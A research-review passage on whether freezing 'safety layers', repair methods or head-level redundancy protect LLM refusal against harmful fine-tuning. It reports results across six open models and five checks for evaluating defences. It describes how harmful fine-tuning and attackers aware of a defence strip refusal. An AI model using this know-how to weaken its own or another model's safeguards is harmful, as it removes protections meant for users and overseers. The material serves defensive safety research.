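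If the damaged model's later layers can still refuse when they receive a healthy state, as these results suggest, freezing the layers up to the transition should protect refusal from harmful training. Lee and colleagues froze those layers in the original models and repeated the harmful training. The table gives ranges over three training runs. Refusal is the share of harmful prompts that the model explicitly refused, and unsafe is the share of replies that Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, judged unsafe.

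| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, original | Refusal after training, frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
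| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

Freezing did not preserve explicit refusal in any of the six. When Lee and colleagues also froze the published safety layers in the four models from the original proposal, refusal fell to between 0.00 and 0.19, and freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere gave similar results. The proposal's own evaluation included the mixtures with harmful examples shown above, although Lee and colleagues describe it as limited to backdoor or ordinary data. In both sets of results, protection weakens as the amount of harmful data grows.

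### Where the damage moved

When Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the Llama model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. It stayed at layer 15 when they froze only layers 0 to 5. As they froze more of the network, the total change in the weights fell to 55% of its size with no layers frozen, but the average change in each trainable part rose to 157%.

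The transition had to move somewhat, because the frozen layers are identical in the original and retrained models and patching them changes nothing. How far above those layers it appears is more informative. In Llama the new transition was about ten layers above the frozen part, but in the other five models it was only two to nine layers above, and in Tülu it moved just from layer 15 to 17. "Relocates" therefore fits Llama best, but explicit refusal was not preserved in any of the six models.

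Patching in the other direction supports the new location. Copying states from the retrained Llama into the original at layers 28, 30 and 31 lowered refusal from at least 0.93 to 0.00. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 0.70 to 0.85.

The first patching result was correct, but it did not justify the defence. In the unrestricted training run, the later layers also changed, but they could still produce refusals from a healthy state. When the earlier layers were frozen, the same kind of training changed the later layers enough to remove refusals on their own. The transition depth shows where one training run did its decisive damage, but training may be able to do the same damage at other depths.

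Freezing all but the last layer affected the models differently. Refusal stayed at 0.66 to 0.73 in OLMo-2-7B and 0.90 to 0.96 in OLMo-2-13B, but fell to 0.11 or less in the other four. The original transition depths would not have predicted this difference, since both OLMo models had transitions near the middle of the network, like Llama and Tülu.

### Where freezing helped

Freezing layers protected refusal when there were few harmful examples. With five, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts if its first 18 layers were frozen and at most 5% if none were. Freezing the last 18 layers instead gave 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered, not only their number. Freezing the early layers also preserved nearly all refusals in OLMo-2-7B and some in Tülu and Qwen. In Yi, freezing later layers worked almost as well, so the benefit there can't be attributed to freezing the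 location identified by patching.

The most realistic test mixed harmful examples into 100 examples of a legitimate task. When 5% were harmful, the frozen Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts and still learned most of the task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a company's model from customers who accidentally include a few harmful examples in their data, but not from someone who can choose how many to include.

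The two scores also differ on how completely freezing failed with 100 examples. Llama Guard classified fewer replies as unsafe in all six frozen models, though the difference was small for Llama. Replies that had no standard refusal phrase but that Llama Guard classified as safe made up 7% of replies without freezing and 30% with it. Two thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning. One repeated a request for a program to steal company data and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical".

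Such a reply gives the user nothing harmful, so counting refusal phrases alone understates the protection. Perhaps the frozen layers still detected the harm, but the later layers stopped producing the usual refusal wording. Scoring the same patching experiments with Llama Guard would help test this, since the transition depth is also based on refusal phrases.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tested ways to repair a model after harmful training. One method, which removes the largest components of the weight change, restored most refusals on four checkpoints under one training setup. On Llama, however, it became less effective after longer training and failed completely against an attacker who knew about it. Lee and colleagues derive five checks from these failures and those of freezing.

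1. **Assume that the attacker knows the defence.** Both freezing and the repair ended with no refusals in tests of this kind.
2. **Report the range in which it works.** Freezing protected Llama with five harmful examples and failed with 100, so a single result at either level would have misled readers.
3. **Test harmless requests.** One repair brought refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
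4. **Compare it with a simpler change of the same size.** One repair filters the weight change using the difference between the base and safety-trained models. Against attackers who had adapted to the other repair, simply shrinking the weight change by the same amount worked just as well.
5. **Give the defender a way to notice failure.** A detector based on the pattern of weight changes flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

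The first and fourth checks matter most for claims about location. Without an informed attacker, a test can't show whether another site would work equally well, and without a matched comparison, any benefit may come from limiting the total change. The evidence behind the checks is still narrow, because all the harmful training used one method and one source of examples, and Lee and colleagues varied the frozen boundary step by step only in Llama.

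### Whether searches agree on a safety region

Before developers can protect a region, they need a search that finds the same one each time. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran four published searches with ten datasets each. The searches select individual weights, neurons, whole layers, or parts of a small set of weights added during fine-tuning. For each search that gave usable results, they measured the overlap between its ten regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$ as

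$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

This "intersection over union" is 1 if all ten regions are identical and 0 if no component appears in all of them. The table shows the range across models. The last column shows the same measurement after removing components that the same search also selects for harmless requests.

| What the search selects | Overlap | Overlap without components for harmless requests |
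|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Individual weights, by effect on the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Added fine-tuning weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. But the overlap score is strict, because each new dataset can only shrink the intersection or enlarge the union. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by about 0.005, so most of these regions overlap far more than chance would predict. An overlap of 0.29 also means that all ten regions share a set of weights that makes up at least 29% of each one. The methods seem to find a common core with uncertain boundaries, and models also use much of that core to handle ordinary requests.

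When they repeated the safety-layers search, the gap between ordinary and malicious requests appeared at similar layers with all ten datasets. They could not reproduce the exact boundaries, partly because the original code for counting refusals was unavailable. The upper boundary in Llama-3 was layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on which set of suspicious-sounding requests they used.

Regions with low overlap could still be useful for protection, since two different sets of weights might protect refusal equally well. Li, Su and colleagues did not test this, and present their results as a consistency check, not a refutation of the defences. Freezing the region identified with one dataset and then fine-tuning on harmful examples from another would show whether the differences matter.

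### Spreading safety over more heads

Developers could train a model so that refusal depends less on any one part, instead of guarding a small region. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with attention heads in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. They scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction, then ablated the highest-scoring heads in four chat models. Ablating even a moderate number, such as 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads, made harmful replies much more common.

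The important heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* had found them mainly in early layers, so where heads are found also depends on the search method.

To spread refusal across more heads, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own replies to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half of the heads. The models couldn't rely on any particular head because it would often be off. The training also included harmless instructions, with all heads active, to preserve the models' other abilities.

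After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers ablated heads. Adversarial prompts had produced harmful replies 38% to 100% of the time before the training, depending on the model and type of prompt. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three models and up to 21% in Qwen2. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than three points, and scores on general exams changed little.

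The ablation results suggest that refusal had become more redundant, but they don't show that redundancy caused the resistance to adversarial prompts. Huang and colleagues compared the new models with the originals, which had not received the extra refusal training. Training a second set of models on the same examples with all heads active would separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of disabling heads.

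They also did not test further harmful fine-tuning, the threat that freezing is meant to address. Redundant heads protect refusal when a few heads are lost, but fine-tuning can change all of them at once, or change later layers so that they no longer respond to the heads' output. Repeating the harmful training on these models with increasing amounts of harmful data would show whether spreading refusal across heads raises the amount needed to break it.
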